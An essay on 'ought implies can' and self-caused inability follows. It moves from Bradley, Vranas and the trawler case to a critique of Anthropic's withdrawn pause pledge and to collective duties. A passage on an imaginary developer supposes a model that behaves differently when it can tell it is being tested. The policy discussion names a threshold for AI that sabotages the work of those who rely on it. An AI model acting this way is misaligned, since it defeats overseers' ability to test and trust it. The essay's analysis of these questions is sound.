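### "Ought" in advice, in ideals and in blame

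Darren Bradley's own solution is that "ought" changes its meaning with the conversation, as "tall" does. Michael Jordan is tall for an ordinary person but not for a basketball player, so "Jordan is tall" can be true in one conversation and false in another. Bradley distinguishes three uses of "ought" and says that the principle treats them differently:

- When people deliberate or give guidance, "ought" implies "can".
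- When people express an ideal, it does not.
- When people assign praise or blame, it does, unless the agent is to blame for the inability.

He tests this on a dialogue by Vranas, who defends the principle but opens his paper with a joke at its expense. A student has a paper due at 9:00. At 8:57 he tells his professor that he went to the movies the night before instead of writing it, and asks what he should do. She says he should hand in a paper by 9:00. He replies that he can't, so he has no obligation to. The student is right that the professor's answer is useless as advice for the next three minutes, but it is correct as a statement about blame, because he chose to go to the movies. If he had spent the past month in a coma, the professor could still state the ideal that students ought to hand in their papers on time, but she could not blame him.

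Bradley derives the exception about blame from a more general principle, rather than adding it just to save the theory. The principle is that if an action foreseeably causes one thing, which foreseeably causes another, the agent is responsible for both. The student could foresee that going to the movies would leave him without a paper, and that he would therefore miss the deadline.

A common objection to theories of this kind is that they imply people aren't disagreeing when they certainly seem to be. If the professor is talking about blame and the student about the next three minutes, they are not contradicting each other. One of Bradley's replies is that they are disputing which conversation to have. The student wants to talk about what to do now because that makes him look better. This seems to me the most useful idea in the literature on self-inflicted inability, since people who plead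 such inability also tend to answer a question about past conduct with a fact about present options. The theory's weakness is that it can explain nearly any survey result by supposing that participants had a different use of "ought" in mind.

Southwood reaches a similar conclusion without claiming that "ought" is ambiguous. He separates the question of what one *ought* to do, which a person answers by forming a belief, from the question of what *to do*, which a person answers by deciding. Someone who has burnt a book cannot sensibly ask whether to return it, even though the fire was his own fault, any more than he can ask whether to kiss his wife yesterday. Returning the book is therefore not "the thing to do". Whether he still *ought* to return it depends partly on how tightly "ought" is connected to deciding, which Southwood leaves open. If the connection is tight, the principle is true.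 If it is loose, the principle could still be true for some other reason, but those who already doubt it can explain its appeal by supposing that people confuse the two questions.

### What Adams still owes Brown

The parties to this dispute agree on almost everything Adams should do at 11:45. He should phone Brown, who could then order or go home. He should apologise, then either go anyway if Brown is willing to wait or arrange another day. If Brown paid for a taxi, Adams should offer to cover the fare. He can do all of this, so no version of "ought implies can" releases him from it.

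Philosophers disagree only about how to explain Adams's duties to warn, repair and compensate. Those who think his duty to meet Brown lasts until noon will call these fallback duties, which apply because he is going to break his promise. Streumer and Vranas hold that the promise no longer binds him and that these duties arise because he has already broken it. For Bradley, they are what "ought" refers to when Adams asks what to do now.

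These duties do not all depend on fault. The driver whose car breaks down should also phone, because Brown needs to know he isn't coming, whatever the cause. He should probably also apologise and offer another day. But he has a much weaker duty to pay for the taxi, unless he had guaranteed that he would come. Agents who cause their own inability therefore owe more, mainly in compensation.

Adams might also make himself unable to call by switching off his phone at 11:46. By the same reasoning, he would breach a duty to call that he could have fulfilled. A person who keeps disabling himself in this way adds breaches without reducing what he owes.

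A requirement can also remain in force when nobody has a duty to meet it. In another of Vranas's examples, a company's tax return is due by 5pm and its accountant is responsible for having it filed. At 4:55 the computer network crashes. The accountant no longer has a duty to get it filed by then, but the tax regulation still applies, and Vranas argues that it may remain obligatory that the return be filed, though not obligatory *for* anyone. He compares this to a fire code that requires every building to have an emergency exit without making owners or builders responsible for providing one. A building without an exit still violates the code. Similarly, an assurance standard can remain the correct measure of a system even when nobody can meet it.

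### The trawler without a licence

Courts have had to decide what happens when a firm pleads an inability that it chose. In *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* (1935), the Privy Council considered the charter (hire) of a steam trawler, the *St. Cuthbert*. Her owners, Ocean Trawlers, had chartered her out in October 1928, and Maritime National Fish later took over the agreement. The charter ran for twelve months and continued from year to year unless one side gave three months' notice, and it allowed the boat to work only in the fishing industry.

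The *St. Cuthbert* fished with an otter trawl, a net that a boat drags through the water. In June 1929 Canada made it an offence to fish with one without a licence from the Minister of Fisheries, who could decide how many vessels were eligible. Lloyd's Law Reports' *Ocean Trawlers, Ltd., v. Maritime National Fish, Ltd* (1935) records that the charter was nevertheless renewed in July 1932, at a lower rate, for another year from that October. In March 1933 Maritime applied for licences for five trawlers and received three, according to PastPaperHero's study guide *Maritime National Fish Ltd v Ocean Trawlers Ltd*. The firm had to choose which boats would get them, and it chose three others. It could no longer lawfully fish with the *St. Cuthbert*, so it argued that the charter had ended. The owners sued for the hire.

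Maritime was relying on the legal doctrine of frustration, which ends a contract when an event outside the parties' control makes it impossible to perform or defeats its purpose. In the English case *Krell v Henry* (1903), a man hired rooms to watch the coronation procession of Edward VII. The King fell ill and the procession did not take place on the planned day. The court held that the man, who had done nothing to cause the cancellation, did not have to pay the rest of the price.

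Maritime lost. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Canada, held that the firm's choice to license other boats decided the matter. The case summary *Maritime National Fish Ltd v Ocean Trawlers Ltd* quotes the court as calling the lost licence "a self induced frustration" for the charterers. The minister had made it impossible for the firm to license all five boats, but the firm could still have licensed the *St. Cuthbert*. The general rule is that a party cannot rely on frustration that results from its own choice.

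The reasoning resembles the time-indexed view of Adams. Let a stand for "the firm gets a licence for the *St. Cuthbert*" and b for "the firm gets licences for its other four boats". Three licences cannot cover five boats, so a ∧ b was impossible, and by "ought implies can" nobody could have been obliged to bring about both. But a alone was possible until the firm made its choice. From ¬◇(a ∧ b) it follows that ¬O(a ∧ b), but not that ¬O a.

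The owners were claiming money, and the firm argued that the boat had become useless to it, not that it could not pay. "Ought implies can" was therefore no objection to the duty the owners were enforcing. The judges required the firm to pay, which it could do, rather than to trawl illegally. Adams's critics likewise ask him to do something he can do, which is to call Brown and pay for the taxi.

Unlike Adams, the firm did nothing obviously wrong. It had too few licences and used them where it preferred. If the Duke experiments are right, ordinary speakers excuse a person who is not to blame for his inability. The legal rule is stricter because it denies the excuse to a party whose own choice caused the inability, even if the choice was reasonable. This makes sense because two boats had to go without a licence, somebody had to bear the loss, and the owners had no say in which boats were left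 out. If the firm could pass the loss on to them, any hirer with an unprofitable contract would have a reason to make itself unable to perform. Maritime had also renewed the charter three years after the licensing law, so it could have asked for a term to cover the risk.

The rule is harder to defend if we change the facts. Suppose Maritime had hired all five boats from five different owners. With three licences, it would have had to leave two boats unlicensed, yet each of their owners could correctly say that the firm might have chosen his boat. A court could still make the firm pay both owners because it had accepted the risk of taking on five contracts. But it would be odd to say that the firm had brought the problem on itself, since it could choose only which two boats went unlicensed.

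### A developer that runs out of time

Suppose an AI developer has adopted an assurance standard that requires a series of safety tests before release. The tests take thirty engineers six months, and the company plans to release its next model on 1 December. It has thirty suitable engineers but keeps them all working on the model's capabilities until October, then announces that it cannot finish the tests in time.

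This is true, and by the time-indexed version of the principle the direct requirement "finish the tests by 1 December" lapsed at the beginning of June, when the last chance to start passed. The company breached its duty at that moment. In May it could still have finished the tests by December, though not along with all the capability work. Like the fishing firm, it did not have enough for everything and chose what would go short.

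The conditional requirement, "do not release unless the tests are finished", never lapsed, because the company can still postpone the release. The company also has duties like those Adams owes Brown. It should have warned its customers and any regulator in June, when it knew it would miss the date, not in October. It should move engineers to the tests now. If customers relied on the December date, it may owe them something for the delay.

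The comparison with the trawler is weakest on compensation. The Privy Council's decision left Maritime free to use its licences as it liked, provided that it paid the hire, which was all that the owners had bargained for. An unsafe AI system may harm people who have no contract with the developer and never agreed to accept money for the risk. If the harm is large enough, the developer will not be able to pay, and nobody can compensate the dead. A company that releases the model and plans to compensate the victims later may be unable to do so, and it would have caused that inability itself. People therefore have to be protected mainly by the duty not to release.

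Not every unfinished test is the developer's fault. The engineers might start on time and find in September that the model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested, which makes half the results worthless. This case is closer to that of the car that breaks down. Bradley's condition of foreseeability distinguishes such cases roughly correctly, though a developer can foresee that some problem is likely, and a sensible schedule leaves time for one. The company still ought to postpone the release, but it has much less to apologise for.

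A useful test is whether the developer could have finished if it had divided its resources reasonably. If no method of assurance exists, more engineers would not have helped, and the developer did not cause its inability. A developer that has hardly tried has little basis for claiming this, since it cannot know what a serious attempt would have achieved. The same test applies when a company says competitors left it no time, although whether it could have dropped out of the race is a separate question.

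It also matters whether the standard was in force when the developer spent the money. The licensing law was already in force when Maritime renewed its charter. If a government introduces a testing requirement in August that would take until February to meet, a developer that spent the spring on capabilities broke no testing rule, though it may have been careless if it knew such a requirement was coming. A fair government would probably give companies time to adjust before the rule took effect. Once it is in force, a company that has not finished its tests has to wait for them.

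Stern argues that the case for "ought implies can" is too weak to let people's capacities determine how much morality may ask of them. Self-inflicted inability gives another reason to agree, because the agent has partly determined those capacities. If a company's safety duties shrank with its safety budget, the company that spent the least would have the fewest duties.

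## Anthropic's pledge to pause, and why it was withdrawn

For more than two years Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, promised to stop developing more dangerous AI if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, explaining that it could not commit to such a standard alone while other developers went ahead. Anthropic never claimed that it was unable to stop, or that it had run out of time like the imaginary developer with the unfinished tests, though its explanation sounds like a plea of inability.

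### The pledge from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, by which it means harms as severe as a threat to human survival. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the first version defined levels of capability and the protective measures each level would need, which it called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before its models reached the next level.

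Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the pledge but reorganised the policy. A *capability threshold* was now an ability that called for stronger protection, such as being able to speed up AI research significantly. *Required safeguards* were the protections against theft of the model and misuse by its users that Anthropic had to have once a model crossed the threshold. Anthropic also took on more of the burden of proof, because it now had to argue that each model was still far enough from the thresholds instead of relying on tests specified in advance. In March 2025, version 2.1 split the threshold for AI research in two, one for automating entry-level research work and one for a dramatic acceleration of progress.

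Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version with the pledge. It summed up the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company had measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. If b stands for "Anthropic trains or deploys a dangerous model" and a for "it has adequate safeguards", the pledge is the conditional requirement O(b → a), which Anthropic could always keep by not training the model.

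Some of the policy's smaller rules were harder to follow. On its policy web page, Anthropic (2026) still lists where it fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that teams would not rush. The policy's first version had also called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before further scaling of up to sixfold made a model dangerous. Anthropic reported that its techniques could not make such predictions confidently. It relied on rough predictions instead and loosened the rule.

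The buffer requirement comes close to being truly unmeetable. If nobody knew how to estimate the buffer, a direct duty to estimate it lapsed. A duty not to scale up without an estimate would still have held, because Anthropic could have waited. Anthropic continued because it judged the risk minimal, which may well have been right for the models of 2024. But a company that could have estimated the buffer might have given the same reason for not doing so.

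### What version 3.0 changed

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower of the two thresholds for AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

For four thresholds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet its own industry-wide recommendation for AI that helps people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, and for AI in a position to sabotage the work of those who rely on it. Its plan and its recommendation differ at the most advanced threshold, automated research. There it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a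 leading state, or the developer's own employees, including its chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic's own plan is a list of projects, such as ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development and systematic checks of Claude's behaviour. Anthropic writes of the recommendations in general that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

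Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which each party acting on its own produces a result that is worse for everyone. It argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

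Some commitments to delay remain in an appendix, but they depend on what competitors are doing. They apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, that meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
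| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their protection |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

The appendix makes no commitment for the case in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. The first commitment does not apply if even one rival is close behind, and the second does not apply if even one rival lacks a good safety argument. The old pledge would have been hardest on Anthropic in this situation, and it would also have protected other people from Anthropic's own models when those people were most exposed to other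 companies' models.

### Four revisions and a threshold

Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still pause when the appendix did not require it, and version 3.1 confirmed in April 2026 that it could. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. This is better than silence, but a company can fulfil a duty to consider pausing without pausing.

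Version 3.2, later in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust oversees the company's public mission alongside its board. Version 3.3, in May, mainly redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

The threshold for automated research caused the most difficulty. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set out two ways to cross it. Either the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress would run at double the rate expected without AI's help, plausibly because of the automation. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms together normally made training nine times more effective each year, the doubled rate would make it 81 times more effective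 (9 × 9), not 18. Version 3.4 made the second route harder by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period that Anthropic observed before AI contributed much. Anthropic reasoned that if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes, this would not indicate a runaway acceleration. The clarification is sensible, though Anthropic made it as its models were approaching the threshold.

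Anthropic's models reached that threshold, or came close to it, within months. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined internal Anthropic data and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. One METR researcher, Ajeya Cotra, concluded that the models had crossed the threshold.

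According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic judged on 9 November that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it amended its share prospectus to state that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

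The old pledge would have required Anthropic to stop if it crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, but under the appendix, crossing one matters only in combination with facts about rivals. In Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the leading American companies as often only a few months apart. Clear evidence of a significant lead would be hard to find in a field that close.

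### A pause that was possible

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote a franker defence of the change than the one in the policy. He saw no plausible way to have the highest safeguards ready in time without pausing, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He also wrote that pausing alone would not be a good idea.

Karnofsky claims that Anthropic cannot both have adequate safeguards and keep pace with its rivals. If he is right, Anthropic has no duty to do both, but, as with the fishing firm that could not license all its boats, this does not settle whether it has a duty to do either one alone. Anthropic also partly controls whether the safeguards are ready "in time," as Karnofsky puts it, because they have to be ready before the company trains or deploys the dangerous model, and it decides when to do that.

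The pledge was conditional, and pausing would have satisfied it. Karnofsky lists pausing as an option but rejects it as unwise. He therefore accepts that Anthropic could pause, so "ought implies can" doesn't support his conclusion. Anthropic has since shown that it can pause. In November 2026 it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else.

The policy's wording overstates Anthropic's inability to follow its recommendations. Anthropic attributes the gap between its plans and those recommendations to the limits of any single developer's power to ensure safety across the industry. One company cannot ensure that, but each recommendation begins with what "a frontier developer" should do, and one developer can either follow it or not build the model that calls for it.

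Anthropic's ability to meet the standard does depend on others in one respect. The recommended security level is the one that would keep out the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. If rival companies and states joined such a regime, a developer would no longer have to defend its models against them, and the standard would become easier to meet. The lack of cooperation therefore makes the direct requirement harder to meet, perhaps impossible for now, but a company can still choose not to train a model.

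"We cannot commit" may also mean that Anthropic could not make the promise *sincerely*. If its leaders expected to think it wrong to pause alone when the time came, they would have misled people by continuing to promise it. This is a good reason to withdraw a promise early, and Anthropic did so before the situation it feared had arisen. Adams would likewise have treated Brown better by calling at nine to say that he no longer wanted lunch, but the call alone would not have settled whether he was entitled to cancel.

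Amodei's recent statements also mix claims about what is possible with judgements about what is desirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds in a parenthesis that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". That would be an odd promise if the company were unable to stop, so he seems to mean that a halt by everybody is infeasible.

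The parenthesis also reverses the burden of proof. Under the old pledge Anthropic would build only if it had adequate safeguards, but under Amodei's statement it will stop only if it becomes convinced that safe AI is impossible. It can therefore keep building when the evidence is inconclusive, which the old pledge forbade. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that the company's systems are safe and will stay under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). If he meant it literally, this is nearly the pledge that version 3.0 withdrew. But Anthropic decides when it is confident, and his speech at the stock exchange binds it even less than a policy that its board can amend.

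### The forecast behind the decision

The remaining argument for withdrawal is a forecast that the world would be more dangerous if Anthropic paused alone than if it continued. The policy contains no estimate of either risk, and Anthropic claims only that a lone pause "could" make the world less safe.

The forecast is most plausible for a long pause. If the highest safeguards are years away, a company that waits for them will lose its customers, many of its researchers and most of its influence, and its knowledge of the most advanced systems will go out of date. In a pause of a few months it would lose much less, because it could keep studying and selling its existing models, which are more capable than almost anyone else's. The argument that a responsible developer would "lose its ability to do safety research" therefore depends on how long the safeguards would take. Karnofsky's remark that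 he saw no path to them in time does not settle that.

An honest forecast also has to include the harms of continuing. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If AI is already helping Anthropic to progress twice as fast, Anthropic's contribution to the race is probably not small. If a leading company stopped, its own models would no longer be a source of danger. Its competitors might feel less pressure, although they might equally use the time to catch up.

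Amodei's theory of how Anthropic does good is also hard to reconcile with the forecast. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", good practices at one company attract talented people, and competitors adopt those practices to keep up. If this works for other safety practices, it could work to some extent for a pledge to pause. GovAI notes that early frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei can reply that this influence is strongest for a company in the lead, and that nobody imitates a company that has fallen out of the race. The reply has some merit, but a company could use it to excuse itself from every commitment that puts it at a disadvantage.

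Even people who accept the forecast could disagree about whether it justifies Anthropic in imposing a risk that it had promised not to impose. In an example that the philosopher Bernard Williams published in 1973, George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, can take a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with much more zeal. A utilitarian, for whom only the results count, will say that George should obviously take the job. Williams thought that this missed something about George's relation to his own actions. Anthropic's choice to continue is harder to justify than George's taking the job in one respect, because Anthropic would be endangering other people as well as compromising its principles. But the danger of losing the race badly may be enormous,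 which would make continuing easier to justify.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The change provoked a long argument on the online forum LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, was among the critics. Much of the argument was about whether Anthropic had broken a promise, whether anyone had relied on it, and whether the older versions of the policy had allowed for such a change.

In one sense, Anthropic did not break its pledge by rewriting it, because the pledge forbade training or deploying dangerous models without adequate safeguards, not revising the policy. Anthropic also had a procedure for revising the policy, and writes that it always meant it to be a "living document". But if the company could remove its central commitment whenever it became inconvenient, the pledge only described what Anthropic intended at the time, and people who took it for more than that had reason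 to feel misled.

A shop may change its returns policy, as customers know, but it should still honour the old terms for people who have already bought something. What Anthropic owes others after withdrawing its pledge likewise depends largely on what they did because of it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He does not say that this practice was the pledge to pause, though for some of them it very likely was. Legislators who took the early frameworks as a model relied on them in a weaker sense, since their laws stay in force whatever Anthropic does. The pledge was mainly supposed to protect the general public, most of whom had never heard of it. They lost protection without having relied on the pledge, and they never agreed to release the company from it.

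The first two versions already contained exceptions. The first allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the second added a broader exception. If another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its models would then add little to the total risk. If Anthropic lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

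Anyone who had read the footnote knew that the pledge was not absolute, which weakens the charge of betrayal. But the footnote applied only once a competitor was behaving dangerously, and by Anthropic's own account that had not yet happened when Version 3.0 removed the general commitment. The footnote therefore did not cover the removal, though withdrawing early may still have been wise, and perhaps the people relying on the pledge should accept it.

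Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, made the criticism directly to Amodei in October 2026. His list of complaints, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes the charge that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, among them delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological content aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these were sacrifices but suspects that other considerations forced several of them. Such a record is a reason to trust Anthropic's judgement, but the pledge was valuable to outsiders because they did not have to rely on that judgement when Anthropic had the most to lose by stopping.

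Anthropic seems to have worried about the same danger when it wrote version 3.0. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of safety goals, and writes that it will try not to make them less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Anthropic is right to reject the idea that standards should shrink to fit abilities, but it expressly declines to call these goals hard commitments.

### Gentle murder

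A developer that is going to continue without adequate safeguards, rightly or wrongly, still has duties about how it continues. These are fallback duties, like a speeding driver's duty to wear a seat belt. They are easy to recognise but hard to state in logic, as the philosopher James Forrester showed in 1984 with a puzzle about "gentle murder".

Forrester imagines a legal system that forbids all murder but treats violent murder as a worse crime than gentle murder. Let m stand for "Smith murders Jones" and g for "Smith murders Jones gently". The puzzle goes:

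1. Smith ought not to murder Jones (O ¬m).
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently (m → O g).
3. Smith does murder Jones (m).
4. So he ought to murder him gently (O g).
5. Murdering someone gently entails murdering them. By the same rule about entailment that made "assure it" imply a duty to build, Smith ought to murder Jones (O m).

The conclusion contradicts the first line. It is also absurd, because a rule about how to commit murder does not give a murderer a duty to commit it.

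Forrester blamed the rule in step 5, and rejecting it would also remove the implied duty to build. Sinnott-Armstrong, who invented the example of Adams and his film, replied that the mistake lies in how step 2 puts the duty into symbols. On his account, if there is a murder, Smith ought to see to it that the murder is gentle, but he has no duty to bring about a gentle murder.

Other logicians treat "if m, then ought g" as a special kind of duty based on a ranking of outcomes. In the best outcomes, Smith kills nobody. Among the outcomes in which he does kill, the best are those in which he kills gently. The fallback duty describes only this second, restricted ranking, so step 4 does not follow, and Smith's first duty still applies while he is breaking it. This account is the most useful one for safety requirements because it explains how people can tell a developer what to do if it ignores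 a requirement without suggesting that ignoring it is permitted.

METR, then named ARC Evals, proposed a fallback duty of this kind in 2023 while promoting responsible scaling policies. It anticipated that a company might feel unable to pause while careless rivals went ahead. Under its proposal, such a company could continue but would have to say openly that its scaling was no longer safe.

On the ranking account, the best outcome is that nobody trains a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The next best is that a developer trains one and admits that its safeguards are inadequate, and the worst is that it trains one and calls it safe. The admission protects nobody directly, but it makes the departure from the standard visible and warns governments and the public, who may be able to stop the whole race when one company cannot. A developer can always admit this, whatever its rivals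 do, so inability could never excuse failing to.

Anthropic has a duty to be candid even if, as someone who accepts its forecast will argue, continuing is not a breach and so needs no fallback. A company entitled to expose people to a serious risk because the alternative is worse still owes them an explanation, as a surgeon does before a dangerous operation. It therefore has to publish much the same information whether it is admitting a breach or justifying a permissible choice.

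### What version 3 asks of a developer that continues

Version 3 keeps a duty of this kind, and in some ways makes it more detailed. In risk reports published every three to six months, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks "in absolute terms", even if they add little to the danger from other companies' models. It must discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds in its table, whether it meets the recommended standard, and why the benefits justify the remaining risks. The recommendations thus remain a standard for judging the company's conduct, just as a building can violate the fire code even if nobody in particular had a duty to provide the exit.

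If Anthropic judges the risk across the industry to be high and justifies continuing partly by pointing to its competitors, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and set out the benefits of continuing. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report, whereas normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. METR's escape clause was a single frank sentence, but these rules also require the company to show its reasoning.

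The duty is weaker in other respects. Anthropic decides whether the risk is significant, and it has nothing to admit as long as it judges the risk low. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the argument about misaligned AI consists largely of claims that particular harms are unlikely or that the company would probably catch them. METR's review partly makes up for this, since it supported the low-risk verdict on automated research and publicly doubted Anthropic's position on the threshold. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and did so. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the reply of co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying the details would help others go faster, and promises a report on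 where Anthropic stands in relation to its own policy.

The duty to seek regulation has also become less definite. Under the old footnote, if Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Under version 3, it has to report the steps it took to alert the public and encourage regulation. A company could meet that requirement by reporting very small efforts, although Anthropic says elsewhere in the policy that it will advocate for its recommendations.

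The greatest difference is that under METR's clause, developers would describe their scaling as unsafe, which nobody would say about a practice they were recommending. Version 3 lets Anthropic report a significant risk and, in the same document, conclude that it was right to proceed. That conclusion may be correct, but with no rule against continuing, a reader can no longer tell from the admission alone that anything has gone wrong. Companies also routinely warn investors of risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a sentence in a prospectus about crossing a threshold is unlikely to alarm many people. To achieve what METR wanted, Anthropic would have to state plainly which of its recommended standards it does not meet, before it trains the next model rather than in a report some months later.

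## Strangers in a subway car: whether an unorganised group can have a duty

Anthropic withdrew its pledge because it thought the danger from AI depends on what all developers do, while one company controls only its own work. That leaves open whether the developers together have a duty that none of them has alone. The philosopher Virginia Held raised the general question in a 1970 article, *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* Her best-known example is a subway car in which strangers watch one person attack another and do nothing.

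*Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid 2016) gives a harder version of the example. The attacker is obviously stronger than any single passenger, so anyone who stepped in alone would probably get hurt too. Two passengers with a minimum of organisation could stop the assault, but the passengers have never met and have no leader or agreed way of making decisions, and nobody moves. Most people feel that the passengers did something wrong, but it is hard to say which duty they breached and who had it.

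### What each passenger could do

Let s stand for "the passengers stop the assault". On the ability reading of "can", no passenger has a duty to bring about s, because none has a choice that guarantees it (¬◇[i]s for every passenger i).

Two passengers, Ann and Ben, could guarantee s together. If [Ann, Ben]s means that their two choices guarantee s whatever anyone else does, then ◇[Ann, Ben]s is true. "Ought implies can" therefore doesn't rule out a joint duty for Ann and Ben. It doesn't show that they have one either, because two strangers may not be the sort of thing that can have a duty.

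Each passenger could still do something smaller. Ann could call the police, then turn to Ben, say "Let's stop this, shall we?" and wait for a nod. Schmid agrees that she ought to, but doubts that her failure to do so captures what went wrong. The victim's complaint is that the passengers let the beating go on, and "you failed to form a team" sounds like a much less serious charge.

Schmid then imagines a passenger who does everything right. She calls the police and appeals to the others for help, but they all avoid her eyes. Held thought that if a random collection is responsible for failing to act, every member is responsible too, though perhaps to different degrees. This passenger is a good counterexample, because she is not to blame. Schmid thinks the passengers, including her, still failed to act together. Someone who rejects collective duties can say more simply that she fulfilled her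 duty to seek help and each of the others broke a duty to respond.

That duty to respond needs careful wording. If it is only "help if the other person helps", Ann and Ben can both sit still without breaking it. Telling each of them to do what is best given what the other will do also fails. If Ben is going to sit still, Ann would only get hurt by standing up, and the same is true for Ben, so both can follow the advice while the victim is beaten. A developer can satisfy "do not build unless it is safe" by doing nothing, but a duty to respond is useless if the passengers can satisfy it that way.

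Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, proposes a stricter condition. A member of a group may leave her part undone only if she reasonably doubts that the others will do theirs *and* is ready to act if they do. Aas adds that if the members ought to be ready, and their readiness makes it likely enough that the group will act, there is little reason to deny that the group has a duty. The readiness has to be visible, though, because two passengers who are secretly willing to help may both do nothing.

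### Only groups that can decide

Blomberg and Petersson (2020), in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, note that most explanations of the subway case separate the collective that has the obligation from whoever receives the moral demand. The philosopher Stephanie Collins thinks that this separation is a mistake, at least for large groups. In Collins's *Abilities and Obligations*, the argument has two premises:

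1. Groups that are not agents cannot make decisions.
2. Only something that can make a decision can have an obligation.
3. So groups that are not agents have no obligations.

Collins holds that a group becomes an agent when there is a commitment to making its beliefs and aims consistent with one another. A parliament has such a commitment, but "carbon emitters" and "humanity" do not. Premise 2 rests on the idea that obligations exist to guide action, and they cannot guide something that has no way of deciding what to do.

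The obvious objection to premise 1 is that everyone in a group might decide the same thing, as when every human being decides to halt climate change. Collins replies that this would be billions of decisions, each controlled by the person who made it. A majority would not make a group decision either, unless the group already had a rule that the majority decides.

Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, supports her with a result that he takes from Philip Pettit, a philosopher who works on group agents. People's individual opinions do not fix what their group thinks. Imagine three companies that own an AI system jointly and agree to release it only if it is both safe and useful:

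| | Is it safe? | Is it useful? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company B | Yes | No | No |
| Company C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The companies release the system if they vote on the two questions separately, but not if they vote on the release itself. Until they choose a procedure, there is no fact about what they have jointly decided.

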